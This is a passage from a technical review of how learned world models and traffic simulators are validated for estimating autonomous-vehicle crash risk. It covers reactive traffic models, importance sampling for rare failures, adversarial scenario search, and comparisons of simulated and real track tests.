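A model can also be wrong about the effects of common actions, because recorded drivers were often reacting to other vehicles. In *ACT-Bench*, Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) instructed world models to bring the car to a gradual stop behind another vehicle. In some of the generated videos, the vehicle in front stopped as well, which they call causal misalignment. Recorded drivers usually stop behind a car because that car is stopping, so the model has probably learned to associate the instruction with a stopping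 car in front.

This error can hide the failures a test is meant to find. Suppose the car in front brakes in 10% of recorded situations, and the driver behind brakes in 99% of those cases and in 1% of the others. Among drivers who did not brake, only about 0.11% had a braking car in front. If the tested car is inattentive and never brakes, a model that has learned this association makes the car in front brake in about 0.11% of rollouts instead of 10%, so the dangerous situation occurs about 90 times less often than it should.

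The risk is greatest for models that receive several seconds of the car's path as a single input, because a recorded path includes the driver's reactions to events in those seconds. Rahmani and colleagues note that earlier surveys of traffic modelling did not address whether models stay valid under such interventions.

Rerunning one recorded incident is harder still. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that a model given only the start of a recording has no information about a car that later emerged from a side street. They ran 186 cases in the CARLA simulator, which can repeat the same world with a different action. The world models Vista and DrivingWorld scored 0.38 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the generated video matches a run without the event, and 1 means that it matches the true outcome.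 Copying evidence from the rest of the recording into the new camera view raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67.

To estimate crash risk, a simulator has to make cars emerge from side streets as often as they do on real roads, but they don't have to emerge in the same rollouts as in the recordings. An engineer who wants to know whether new software would have avoided a particular crash does need the simulator to match the recording in this way.

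### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for generative world models used to evaluate driving software. They adapted the levels from the procedures for accrediting traditional simulators, and a model must pass each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks plausible and stays coherent |
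| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator refuses to judge anything outside them |
| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can tell the simulator's failures from the tested car's |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, results in simulation predict results in reality |

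They tried the lower levels on two models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, using ACT-Bench to measure how well each followed commands. ACT-Bench pairs short clips from the nuScenes dataset with a path the car should take next. The world model generates about four seconds of video, and a separate network, the ACT-Estimator, infers the manoeuvre and the path from that video. On real video, the ACT-Estimator identifies the manoeuvre correctly 94% of the time. In the original ACT-Bench study, by Arai and colleagues, Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 30.72% of cases and the team's own model, Terra, did so in 44.11%.

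The new trial used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres:

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Same, using features more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Commanded manoeuvre carried out (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Success: final position within 3 m of the command | 8% | 28% |
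| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the better video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Even in Epona's video, the car usually ended more than 3 metres from where it should have been. Both models were poor at starting and stopping. If the tested car brakes for a pedestrian and the generated video shows it driving on, the simulator may report a crash that the car would have avoided.

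The time limits in the last row are generous. Oefinger and colleagues limited the average error to 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, so that the car would stay in its lane. But that average covers the whole period, including the first moments, when the error is close to zero. If the error grows steadily, it reaches about 3.4 metres by the end of either model's period.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Vista's videos came from the original study, in which the model accepted one command per round of about two seconds, while the team generated Epona's videos with its own adapter. The models also differ in design, size and training data, so we cannot tell from the trial why Epona followed commands better. Two models are enough to show that the one with better video isn't always better at following commands, but too few to show how often this happens.

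More importantly for crash risk, ACT-Bench measures whether the camera moves as commanded, not whether other road users react correctly. Arai and colleagues removed clips in which something ahead might have interfered with the manoeuvre. The time limits also compare the generated path with the command rather than with measured vehicle motion. The trial therefore leaves most of L2 and all of L3 and L4 untested.

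### Whether simulated drivers react as people would

Traffic models, which simulate movement without images, must also respond correctly to the tested car. In ReactSim-Bench, Zhang, Peng and colleagues made the recording car follow a new path and counted the collisions in which another road user hit it and was at fault. SMART, the token-based traffic model, averaged 0.0125 such collisions per scenario when it controlled every vehicle, including the recording car. When that car followed its new path independently, the average was about 11 times higher, at 0.1419. A model that controls every road user can coordinate all their movements, which it cannot do when separate software drives one of the cars.

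Some of the increase comes from the conflict-prone paths. But the team also required that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision, so attentive people would probably crash much less often than SMART's drivers did. Nobody has measured how often people crash in these scenarios.

Simulated drivers may also avoid crashes that real drivers could not. In the same test, 9.74% of the accelerations in SMART's traffic were outside physical limits, compared with 0.16% in the recordings. Some of these may be harmless jumps between movement tokens, but others could be impossibly hard braking that prevents a crash the tested car would have caused.

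A more realistic model does not always react better. The motion-prediction model MTR matched the recordings less closely than CTG, an early diffusion model, but had fewer at-fault collisions per scenario (0.15 versus 0.62).

Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, ran a milder test in which the recording car repeated its real path while a model controlled everyone else. In one scene, the model TrafficBots predicted that the car would drive through a junction, but the car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated driver behind ran into it. By their measure, taking that one car out of the model's control noticeably worsened the simulation in 16.7% of scenes for TrafficBots and 35.6% for GUMP, but only 0.6% for SMART.

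SMART's near-perfect result seems to contradict ReactSim-Bench. The two studies used different datasets and measures, but the most likely explanation is action coverage. SMART learns from recorded histories, which resemble those a car produces when it repeats its real path but not when it takes a new one. Repeating the recorded drive is therefore a useful check for obvious faults, but passing it is weak evidence that the simulator will respond correctly to new manoeuvres.

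Schofield and colleagues also propose a remedy called control dropout. During training, each road user has a 10% chance of following its real path instead of the model's prediction, so the model learns not to rely on controlling everyone. Control dropout cut TrafficBots' rate from 16.7% to 7.2% and barely changed its realism score.

The choice of traffic model can change a car's apparent crash rate about threefold. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports that the same rule-based driving software collided with other road users at a rate of 10.5% in the AutoWorld simulator and 34.5% in Nexus, another learned simulator. For a learned driving system, the rates were 13.1% and 38.3%. The rule-based software appears safer in both simulators, but at least one of them must be giving a badly wrong estimate of the absolute risk.

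The choice of simulated traffic can also change how planners rank. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), a program that repeated the human driver's recorded path scored 75.86 out of 100 in traffic made up of rule-based drivers, while a planner called PDM-Closed scored 91.64. In traffic made up of learned reactive drivers, the human path scored 94.25 and PDM-Closed 90.62. The learned traffic looks more credible here, since a person drove the recorded path on a real road.

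Developers of video models have also begun training them to react to the tested car. *ReactDrive* (2026) reports that when the tested car departs from the recording, its model's videos contain fewer potential collisions than those of other methods, though fewer collisions do not necessarily make the videos more realistic. Human judges preferred its model's reactions.

### How people treat a self-driving car

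People may also respond differently to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) identified 706 drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset who changed lanes to cut in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 who cut in ahead of a human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. The difference remained when they compared only cases with similar speeds.

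One explanation is that people expect the car to give way. Another is that the Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which changes who cuts in and how. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

A traffic model that treats the tested car like any other would miss this difference, which could raise or lower crash risk. Gaps under 10 metres were more common in front of the Waymo car (68.0% against 51.8%), but gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous, were less common (9.1% against 14.4%). By the paper's count, the gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases.

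There is similar evidence for following distance. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) summarises field studies in which people followed automated vehicles at shorter gaps, but warns that data collected by the automated vehicles may be biased. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) finds few studies of how automated vehicles affect human drivers, and even fewer on lane changes.

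The most relevant recordings are of drives by the tested software or a close predecessor. They would be more useful still if the developer randomly varied the car's behaviour within safe limits, for example by making it brake slightly earlier on half of its approaches to a junction. Because the early braking would not depend on the surroundings, any difference in how other drivers behaved would be a response to it. Developers cannot try dangerous manoeuvres at random on public roads, so they have to measure reactions to those on test tracks or with people in driving simulators.

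### Predicting closed-loop results from tests without feedback

Because simulating reactions is difficult and slow, many researchers use open-loop tests. The driving software plans a path from a recorded scene, and a program scores the plan without letting the software respond to what happens next. The benchmark NAVSIM scores four-second plans for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

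*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90 across eight driving systems. An older metric, distance from the human driver's path, did not correlate significantly with closed-loop results (−0.36 across seven systems).

NAVSIM's collision score, which is more relevant to crash risk than its overall score, had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop result. Both scores' correlations are very uncertain because only eight systems were compared. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.5 to 0.98 for the overall score's correlation and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision score's. The closed-loop result is also a score rather than a crash rate. Bench2Drive multiplies a route's score by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle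 and by 0.7 for driving too slowly, so a cautious system can lose nearly as many points as one that crashes. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in the closed-loop ranking, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add some of the missing feedback. Their test first scores the software's plan for a recorded scene. It then presents scenes prepared in advance, which start from various positions near where the human driver was four seconds later, and scores the software's plan for each. With $s_1$ as the first score and $s_2^i$ as the score from starting position $x^i$, the result is

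$$s=s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w^i s_2^i}{\sum_i w^i},\qquad w^i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat x$ is the position the software's own first plan would have reached. Starting positions close to $\hat x$ therefore count most, and the test can show whether the software recovers from its own small errors.

Across 83 planners, this score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop test. The planners ranged from programs that hold a constant speed to trained networks, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The planners also received the true positions of other vehicles, so the comparison did not test the rendered images. Both the new test and the closed-loop simulator used the Intelligent Driver Model to move surrounding cars, so their results could agree closely even if both were wrong in the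 same way about how people react.

### Refusing to give a verdict

A simulator that cannot extrapolate reliably could at least detect unfamiliar situations and give no result for them, as L2 requires. Oefinger and colleagues suggest two techniques for this, but say that no reliable protocols yet exist for setting a simulator's limits and detecting when a situation falls outside them.

Out-of-distribution detection scores how much a situation differs from the training data and rejects those above a threshold. Conformal prediction is one way to set that threshold. For example, with 999 recorded scenes held out of training and ranked from least to most unusual, the detector rejects any new scene more unusual than the 990th. If the new scene comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the chance of rejecting it is at most 1%. This limits how often the detector wrongly rejects familiar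 scenes, but not how often it wrongly accepts unfamiliar ones. The detector also has to consider the car's action along with the scene, because in the merging example the motorway looks ordinary and only the 8-metre gap is new.

The other technique is to train several models on the same recordings, starting from different random weights, and compare their rollouts. Where data are plentiful, the models should agree. If some behave like model A in the merging example and others like model B, their disagreement is a reason to refuse an estimate. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the estimate is reliable, because all the models may extrapolate in the same way. For example, if every model has learned that drivers keep their speed when someone merges, they will all predict a crash.

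Refusals also leave a gap in the risk estimate. If the simulator refuses a share $r$ of scenarios, the total failure probability is

$$\theta=(1-r)\,\theta_{\text{accepted}}+r\,\theta_{\text{refused}}$$

Suppose the simulator rejects one scenario in 1,000 and estimates a crash risk of 1 in a million for the rest. Without other evidence about the rejected scenarios, the total risk could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If track tests showed that at most 1% of them end in a crash, this upper limit would fall to about 11 in a million, which is 11 times the simulated figure. A developer who discards the rejected scenarios assumes they are as safe as the rest, but they may well be unfamiliar to the driving software too.

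## Searching for rare failures inside a learned simulator

Estimating a simulated crash risk of 1 in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million rollouts if they are drawn directly from the simulator's distribution. Including camera images made rollouts about 15 times slower in the simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built. Developers therefore steer simulations towards danger. Some methods track how much this distorts the traffic, so they can still estimate a crash probability, while others only produce examples of crashes.

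### Importance sampling

Let $Q$ be the simulator's distribution of trajectories, as before, and let $G$ be another distribution in which danger is more common. Importance sampling draws $N$ trajectories from $G$ and computes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{Q(x_i)}{G(x_i)}$$

where $I$ marks failures, as before, and the ratio $Q/G$ is the weight of a trajectory. If $G$ makes a trajectory 1,000 times too common, each occurrence counts for only a thousandth.

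Suppose the simulated car crashes only after violent cut-ins. These occur in 1 of 10,000 simulated scenarios, and the car crashes in 1% of them, so its simulated risk is 1 in a million. Now suppose $G$ puts a violent cut-in into half of all scenarios and changes nothing else. Each scenario with a violent cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and one rollout in 200 ends in a crash. After 20,000 rollouts there are about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or 1 in a million. With 100 crashes, the error is about 10%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 100 million rollouts to match that.

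The ideal $G$ is the simulator's own distribution restricted to failures. Every rollout drawn from it ends in a crash and has a weight of exactly $Q(F)$, so a single rollout gives the right answer. But *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) points out that building this $G$ requires already knowing $Q(F)$, and warns that a poorly chosen $G$ can make the estimate less precise than plain Monte Carlo.

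### Learning where the danger is

Adaptive methods approach the ideal distribution in rounds. O'Kelly and colleagues used one of these, the cross-entropy method, on a stretch of Californian motorway with six cars. Each scenario consisted of the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, plus 404 numbers from the neural network that drove the other five. In each round, the program drew 5,000 scenarios, ranked them by the shortest time to collision, and used importance weights to fit a new sampling distribution to the most dangerous 1%. In the resulting distribution, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

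The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, but that comparison leaves out the rollouts used for the search itself. For the rarest event in the test of a lidar-based system, 100,000 rollouts after the search gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, compared with 14.1 for the same number of plain rollouts. However, the search had already used 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts. Plain sampling with all 600,000 rollouts would have had a standard error of about 5.8, making it more precise than the search for the same number of rollouts.

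The search did save rollouts overall in the test of a camera-based system, where O'Kelly and colleagues reused their settings. They used only 20,000 rollouts for the search and 50,000 more for the estimate, while plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 177,000 to reach the same precision.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from the company Comma AI. They used adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

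$$Q(f<\gamma)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f<L_k \mid f<L_{k-1}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the shortest time to collision in a rollout, $\gamma$ is the threshold for failure, and the levels $L_k$ fall in steps from infinity to $\gamma$. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might be split into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each level, the program replaces the safest rollouts with copies of more dangerous ones, then varies the copies at random while preserving the simulator's distribution. A network trained on the failures then served as the sampling distribution $G$. Sampling from $G$ reduced the variance of the estimate about a hundredfold compared with plain Monte Carlo, even when plain Monte Carlo was given extra rollouts to match the computation used by the search.

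About 1 in 10,000 ten-second simulations had a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, or one every 1,250 miles. The study also found faults that engineers could act on. For example, when the sun blinded the camera, OpenPilot's vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner gave that uncertainty too little weight and accelerated into the car.

The estimated rate is less trustworthy. Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which the simulator could not model, so some simulated crashes might not happen on real roads. OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles by then, enough for about 8,000 crashes or near misses at that rate, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the threshold includes near misses and human drivers were there to take over.

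### Changing one vehicle at a time

In heavy traffic, importance weights become hard to control. The weight of a whole trajectory is a product over time steps:

$$w=\prod_t \frac{q(u_t\mid s_t)}{g(u_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the traffic, $u_t$ is what the other road users do, $q$ is the probability the traffic model assigns to $u_t$, and $g$ is the altered probability. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that the tested car's software and the laws of motion cancel out of the weight because they are the same in both distributions. An assessor can therefore test software without knowing how it works. But if $g$ altered 20 vehicles at 80 steps, the weight would be a product of 1,600 ratios. Such products vary so much that a few rollouts can dominate the estimate.

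The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment of Feng, Liu and colleagues avoids this by altering one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. At each step, the program scores every possible manoeuvre of every nearby vehicle:

$$V(u)= q(u\mid s)\times \Pr(\text{crash}\mid s,u)$$

The program adds up each vehicle's scores and changes the behaviour of the one with the highest total. All other vehicles keep their normal probabilities, so their ratios equal 1. Suppose the car alongside has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment, and the program raises this to 1 in 10. The rollout's weight then shrinks by a factor of 1,000 if the car cuts in and grows by about 11% if it doesn't.

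The program can't calculate in advance how likely the tested car is to crash after a given manoeuvre, so Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver as a stand-in, or surrogate, for that car.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, measured the reduction in the number of tests needed for simulated overtaking, where the car being overtaken may itself pull out to pass a slower one. For one simple driving model, plain simulation took 123 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The adversarial environment took 4.5 million when it weighted three surrogates equally, and 2.8 million after the program adjusted the weights to the tested car.

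### Unbiased only for the simulator

Papers on these methods often describe their estimates as unbiased. This means that the average over many repeated studies equals the crash probability in the simulator:

$$\mathbb{E}_G\!\left[I(x)\frac{Q(x)}{G(x)}\right]=\int I(x)\,Q(x)\,dx = Q(F)$$

This calculation does not use the real distribution $P$. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic rendering or unrealistic models of human behaviour.

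In the cut-in example, suppose violent cut-ins really happen in 1 of 1,000 scenarios, ten times as often as in the simulator. The 20,000 rollouts would still produce the same 100 crashes, because $G$ puts a cut-in into half of them either way. But the weight should be 0.002 instead of 0.0002, so the true risk is 10 in a million and the estimate is ten times too low. The 95% interval, 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, misses the true risk, and running 2 million rollouts would only narrow it to between 0.98 and 1.02.

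Plain Monte Carlo would have the same bias. Importance sampling produces a very narrow interval around the wrong value with less computation. But it also shows which of the model's probabilities the estimate depends on, in this case the frequency of violent cut-ins, which a developer can check against recordings.

Calculating the weights also requires the traffic model's probabilities. Token-based models such as SMART provide these probabilities, which are much harder to obtain from diffusion models. No choice of $G$ can make the estimate include movements that the simulator cannot generate, because their weight is zero.

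### Failures that the search misses

An estimate can also be wrong about the crash risk within the simulator itself. Suppose the car in the cut-in example has a second fault, which causes a crash in 1 in a million ordinary scenarios. Its total simulated risk is then 2 in a million. Half of the 20,000 rollouts have no cut-in, so there is a 1% chance that any of them reveals this fault. In the other 99% of studies, the estimate is about 1 in a million, with the same narrow interval as before. In the remaining 1%, a single crash with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 100 in a million. Almost every study is therefore wrong by a factor of two or more, even though the average over all studies is correct.

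Yang and colleagues produced this kind of error deliberately. They tested a car in an adversarial environment whose surrogate drove more cautiously than the car. The surrogate would have avoided some of the situations in which the car crashed, so the environment rarely created them, and the estimate never converged to the crash rate found by plain simulation. Combining a normal, an aggressive and a cautious surrogate solved the problem for all three cars they tested. The combination would still miss a fault that none of the surrogates has, such as a camera that fails in low sun.

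A more general safeguard is a defensive mixture, in which a fixed share $\alpha$ of the rollouts comes from the simulator's unaltered distribution. If the weights use the whole mixture as the denominator, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the method needs at most about ten times as many rollouts as plain Monte Carlo, however badly the rest of the mixture fits. Renganathan and Booth also mix in the unaltered distribution, so that the search eventually reaches isolated failure regions. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) adds a distribution that favours extreme values and reduces its share as the search proceeds.

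A defensive mixture limits the error from a poorly chosen sampling distribution, but a short study can still miss some types of crash. If 10% of 20,000 rollouts are ordinary and none of them reveals a new type of crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 2,000 on the simulated risk of such crashes. Lowering this limit to 1 in a million takes 3 million ordinary rollouts, which is still far fewer than 100 million.

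### Crashes that exist only in the simulator

A search for crashes can turn up faults in the simulator as well as faults in the driving software, and it does not separate the two. Suppose a simulator produces realistic crashes 1 time in a million and false ones 9 times in a million, for instance because two simulated drivers enter a junction at the same moment. Then 90% of the crashes returned by an ideal importance sampler will be false. A program that looks for the easiest crash to produce may return only false crashes.

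The way the program measures danger can also skew the search. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated the time to collision from the centre of the tested car and ended each run when the vehicles touched. A car that scrapes the side gets closer to the centre than one that hits a bumper, so sideswipes counted as the most dangerous events, and the search produced many of them. The team also limited how far the search could change the network that controlled the simulated drivers, to keep their behaviour reasonably human. Such limits reduce the number of false crashes, but they can also exclude real ones.

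To check whether a simulated crash is realistic, an engineer can first look for movements that exceed the limits of tyres and brakes. If the movements are possible, the engineer can find the step that made the crash hard to avoid and check how many recordings support the model's probability for it. Rerunning the scene with a different traffic model or renderer also helps, since many of the crashes in the RECAST experiment depended on how the renderer drew one vehicle. If the car failed to detect something, the engineer can run its detector on real images taken in similar conditions.

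A simulated crash that nobody could have avoided could also happen on a real road. Liu and colleagues leave unavoidable collisions out of their test of basic driving skills. This makes sense for a pass-or-fail test, but an estimate of the total crash rate has to include them at their real frequency.

Engineers can also correct the estimate by reviewing a random sample of the simulated crashes, chosen in proportion to their weights. If 30 out of 100 look realistic, the rate of realistic crashes in the simulator is about 30% of the original estimate, with a 95% interval of 22% to 40%. This correction can only lower the estimate, because engineers can't review crashes that the simulator failed to produce.

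### Finding failures without estimating their rate

Some newer methods generate crashes efficiently but don't calculate weights. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce sensor errors that make a simulated car crash at a junction. The tested car follows a simple rule, and one other car approaches from one of four directions. The tested car measures the other car's position and speed 23 times, each time with some error. The program starts with random errors and trains the diffusion model on the tenth of the runs in which the cars came closest. The model then generates the next batch of errors, and the cycle repeats.

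To find the real distribution of failures in this simulator, the team spent three weeks running plain simulations on a computer cluster, including 707 million for the rarest case. They compared these failures with the generated ones using two measures, coverage and density. Both use a ball around each failure from the plain simulations, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of balls that a generated failure falls into, divided by $k$, so it is high when generated failures resemble common failures from the plain simulations.

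| Other car comes from | Failures per million plain runs | Diffusion runs that fail | Cross-entropy runs that fail | Density, diffusion | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | – |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

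In the rarest case, the diffusion model produced failures about 147,000 times as often as plain simulation. The cross-entropy method found none, because it assumed the failures formed a single bell-shaped cluster when they were widely scattered. When the other car came from the west, however, the diffusion model left more than half of the failures uncovered, although its examples there were realistic, as measured by density. A search can therefore produce realistic failures without finding every type. Calculating coverage also requires a large collection of failures from plain simulation, which a developer with a very safe car doesn't have.

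The failure share of 21.3% doesn't measure how often the car crashes. Wang and colleagues took their crash rates from the plain simulations, but those rates don't apply to real cars because the team chose the size of the sensor errors to get enough failures. The other road user was a simple rule-based car, so it is still unknown how well the method would work with learned traffic.

*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (December 2025) starts from examples of crashes instead. A network reduces the relative position, direction and speed of two vehicles just before a crash to five numbers. Front impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes form separate clusters when plotted by these numbers. When a simulated driver's numbers come close to one of the clusters, the program adjusts the traffic model in up to 30 small steps to bring them closer.

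When the target was a left sideswipe on a one-way road, this raised the share of runs with a collision to 20.0%, from 1.7% for a baseline that always picks the most dangerous of a few predicted movements. When the target was a front impact, the share of runs with any collision rose from 4.5% to 7.9%, but the share with a front impact fell from 1.6% to 0.6%. Despite the title, the crash examples were synthetic. For the one-way road, the team combined cars that had been in nearly the same place at different times, and for the junction they ran a traffic model until it produced collisions. Similarity to these examples is therefore weak evidence that the generated crashes are realistic. Because the program changes the traffic model without calculating weights, the collision shares measure how well the search works, not how dangerous the tested car is.

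### Reporting a range

Because more rollouts narrow only the sampling error, a developer should also report how much the estimate depends on the traffic model. Importance sampling makes this cheap. To see what a different model $Q'$ would give, one can reuse the same rollouts with new weights:

$$\hat\theta' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{Q'(x_i)}{G(x_i)}$$

If 70% of the weighted crashes involve exactly one violent cut-in and the rest involve none, doubling the frequency of violent cut-ins raises the estimate by 70%. This works as long as the existing rollouts include the failures that $Q'$ makes likely. Otherwise, the developer has to run new rollouts.

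Another option is to train several traffic models and report each one's estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues trained such an ensemble, but they fitted one distribution to it and estimated a single probability. If five models give risks of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 10 in a million, reporting only the average of 2.9 would leave out the more useful finding that the highest estimate is 20 times the lowest.

A more cautious developer could report the worst case over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of plausible models:

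$$\theta_{\max}=\max_{Q'\in\mathcal{M}} Q'(F)$$

Whether this number is useful depends on the choice of $\mathcal{M}$. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains every distribution within 0.01 nats of the simulator, the worst case is so high that no car could pass, because KL divergence barely constrains the probability of rare failures. The worst case is more informative when $\mathcal{M}$ is built around specific uncertain quantities.

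For the cut-in example, suppose the simulator's frequency of 1 in 10,000 comes from 10 violent cut-ins in 100,000 recorded scenarios. The 95% interval is then 0.48 to 1.84 in 10,000. Suppose also that plausible models of how drivers cut in give the tested car a crash probability of between 0.5% and 3% per cut-in. The risk is then between 0.24 and 5.5 in a million. This range is much wider than the 0.8 to 1.2 in a million from sampling error alone, and only better data on cut-ins can narrow it. It still leaves out any danger missing from every model in the set.

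## Testing whether simulated and real outcomes agree

Running more simulations cannot reveal a simulator's bias, so developers have to compare simulated results with real ones. The most direct way is a paired test, in which the same driving system drives the same scenario in reality and in simulation.

### Repeating simulated tests on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran such tests with a full-size car driven by Apollo, Baidu's open-source software. Their simulator was a copy of a Californian test track built from laser scans and photographs, not a learned simulator. In every test the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

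The team simulated 1,294 variants, of which 2% were unsafe. They then repeated seven of them on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Variants | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe variants | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In real-world tests, 5 of 8 runs of the scenarios that failed in simulation were unsafe, and 14 of 15 runs of the safe variants stayed safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second.

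The distances agreed much less well. One variant had a minimum distance of 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in one of its track runs. In another, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Part of this disagreement arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove that error, the team simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the actual timing from the track. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 on a scale that counts a metre and a second equally. Repeats of the same simulation differed by 1 to 4.

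Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs, so such samples are small. Even if the eight runs of simulated failures were independent, 5 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 91%.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small indoor car and on a copy of it in a game engine. One was a neural network that steers from camera images, and the other was a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while a computer inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

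| Driving system and course | Failures, real | Failures, simulated | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
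| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator gave too many failures in some rows and too few in others, while mixed reality matched the real number in every row. When the team gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight hard runs both in reality and in simulation. The failures that the simulator had missed in the hard runs therefore came from sensing, not from the way the car moved.

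### Comparing learned simulators with real drives

Tests of learned simulators have been much weaker. *DecoupleGS* (2026) runs the driving network UniAD on real images of a drive and on four simulators' renderings of the same drive. The shortest time to collision was 3.5 seconds with the real images and 3.3, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.4 seconds with the simulated ones, so all four simulators made the car look closer to a crash than it was. But UniAD's plans did not control the car in this comparison, and the paper has no real-world results to compare with its closed-loop simulations, in which they did.

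*Sim2Val* (2025), discussed in the next section, goes further by pairing events from real road tests with closed-loop simulations of the same events. Simulated and real values correlated highly for lane-centring error and for distance to the nearest road user. Both can be measured on every drive, whereas a crash rate depends on the few drives in which something goes wrong.

### Looking for a simulated failure in recordings

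To check whether a detector that misses a pedestrian in simulation also misses one in real images, a developer first has to find recordings of similar scenes. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) automates this search. The developer describes the scene where the detector failed in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. The description might specify a car 4 to 10 metres ahead that is not in a junction. A recorded scene matches if the program has any chance of generating it. The recording may also contain road users that the program does not describe.

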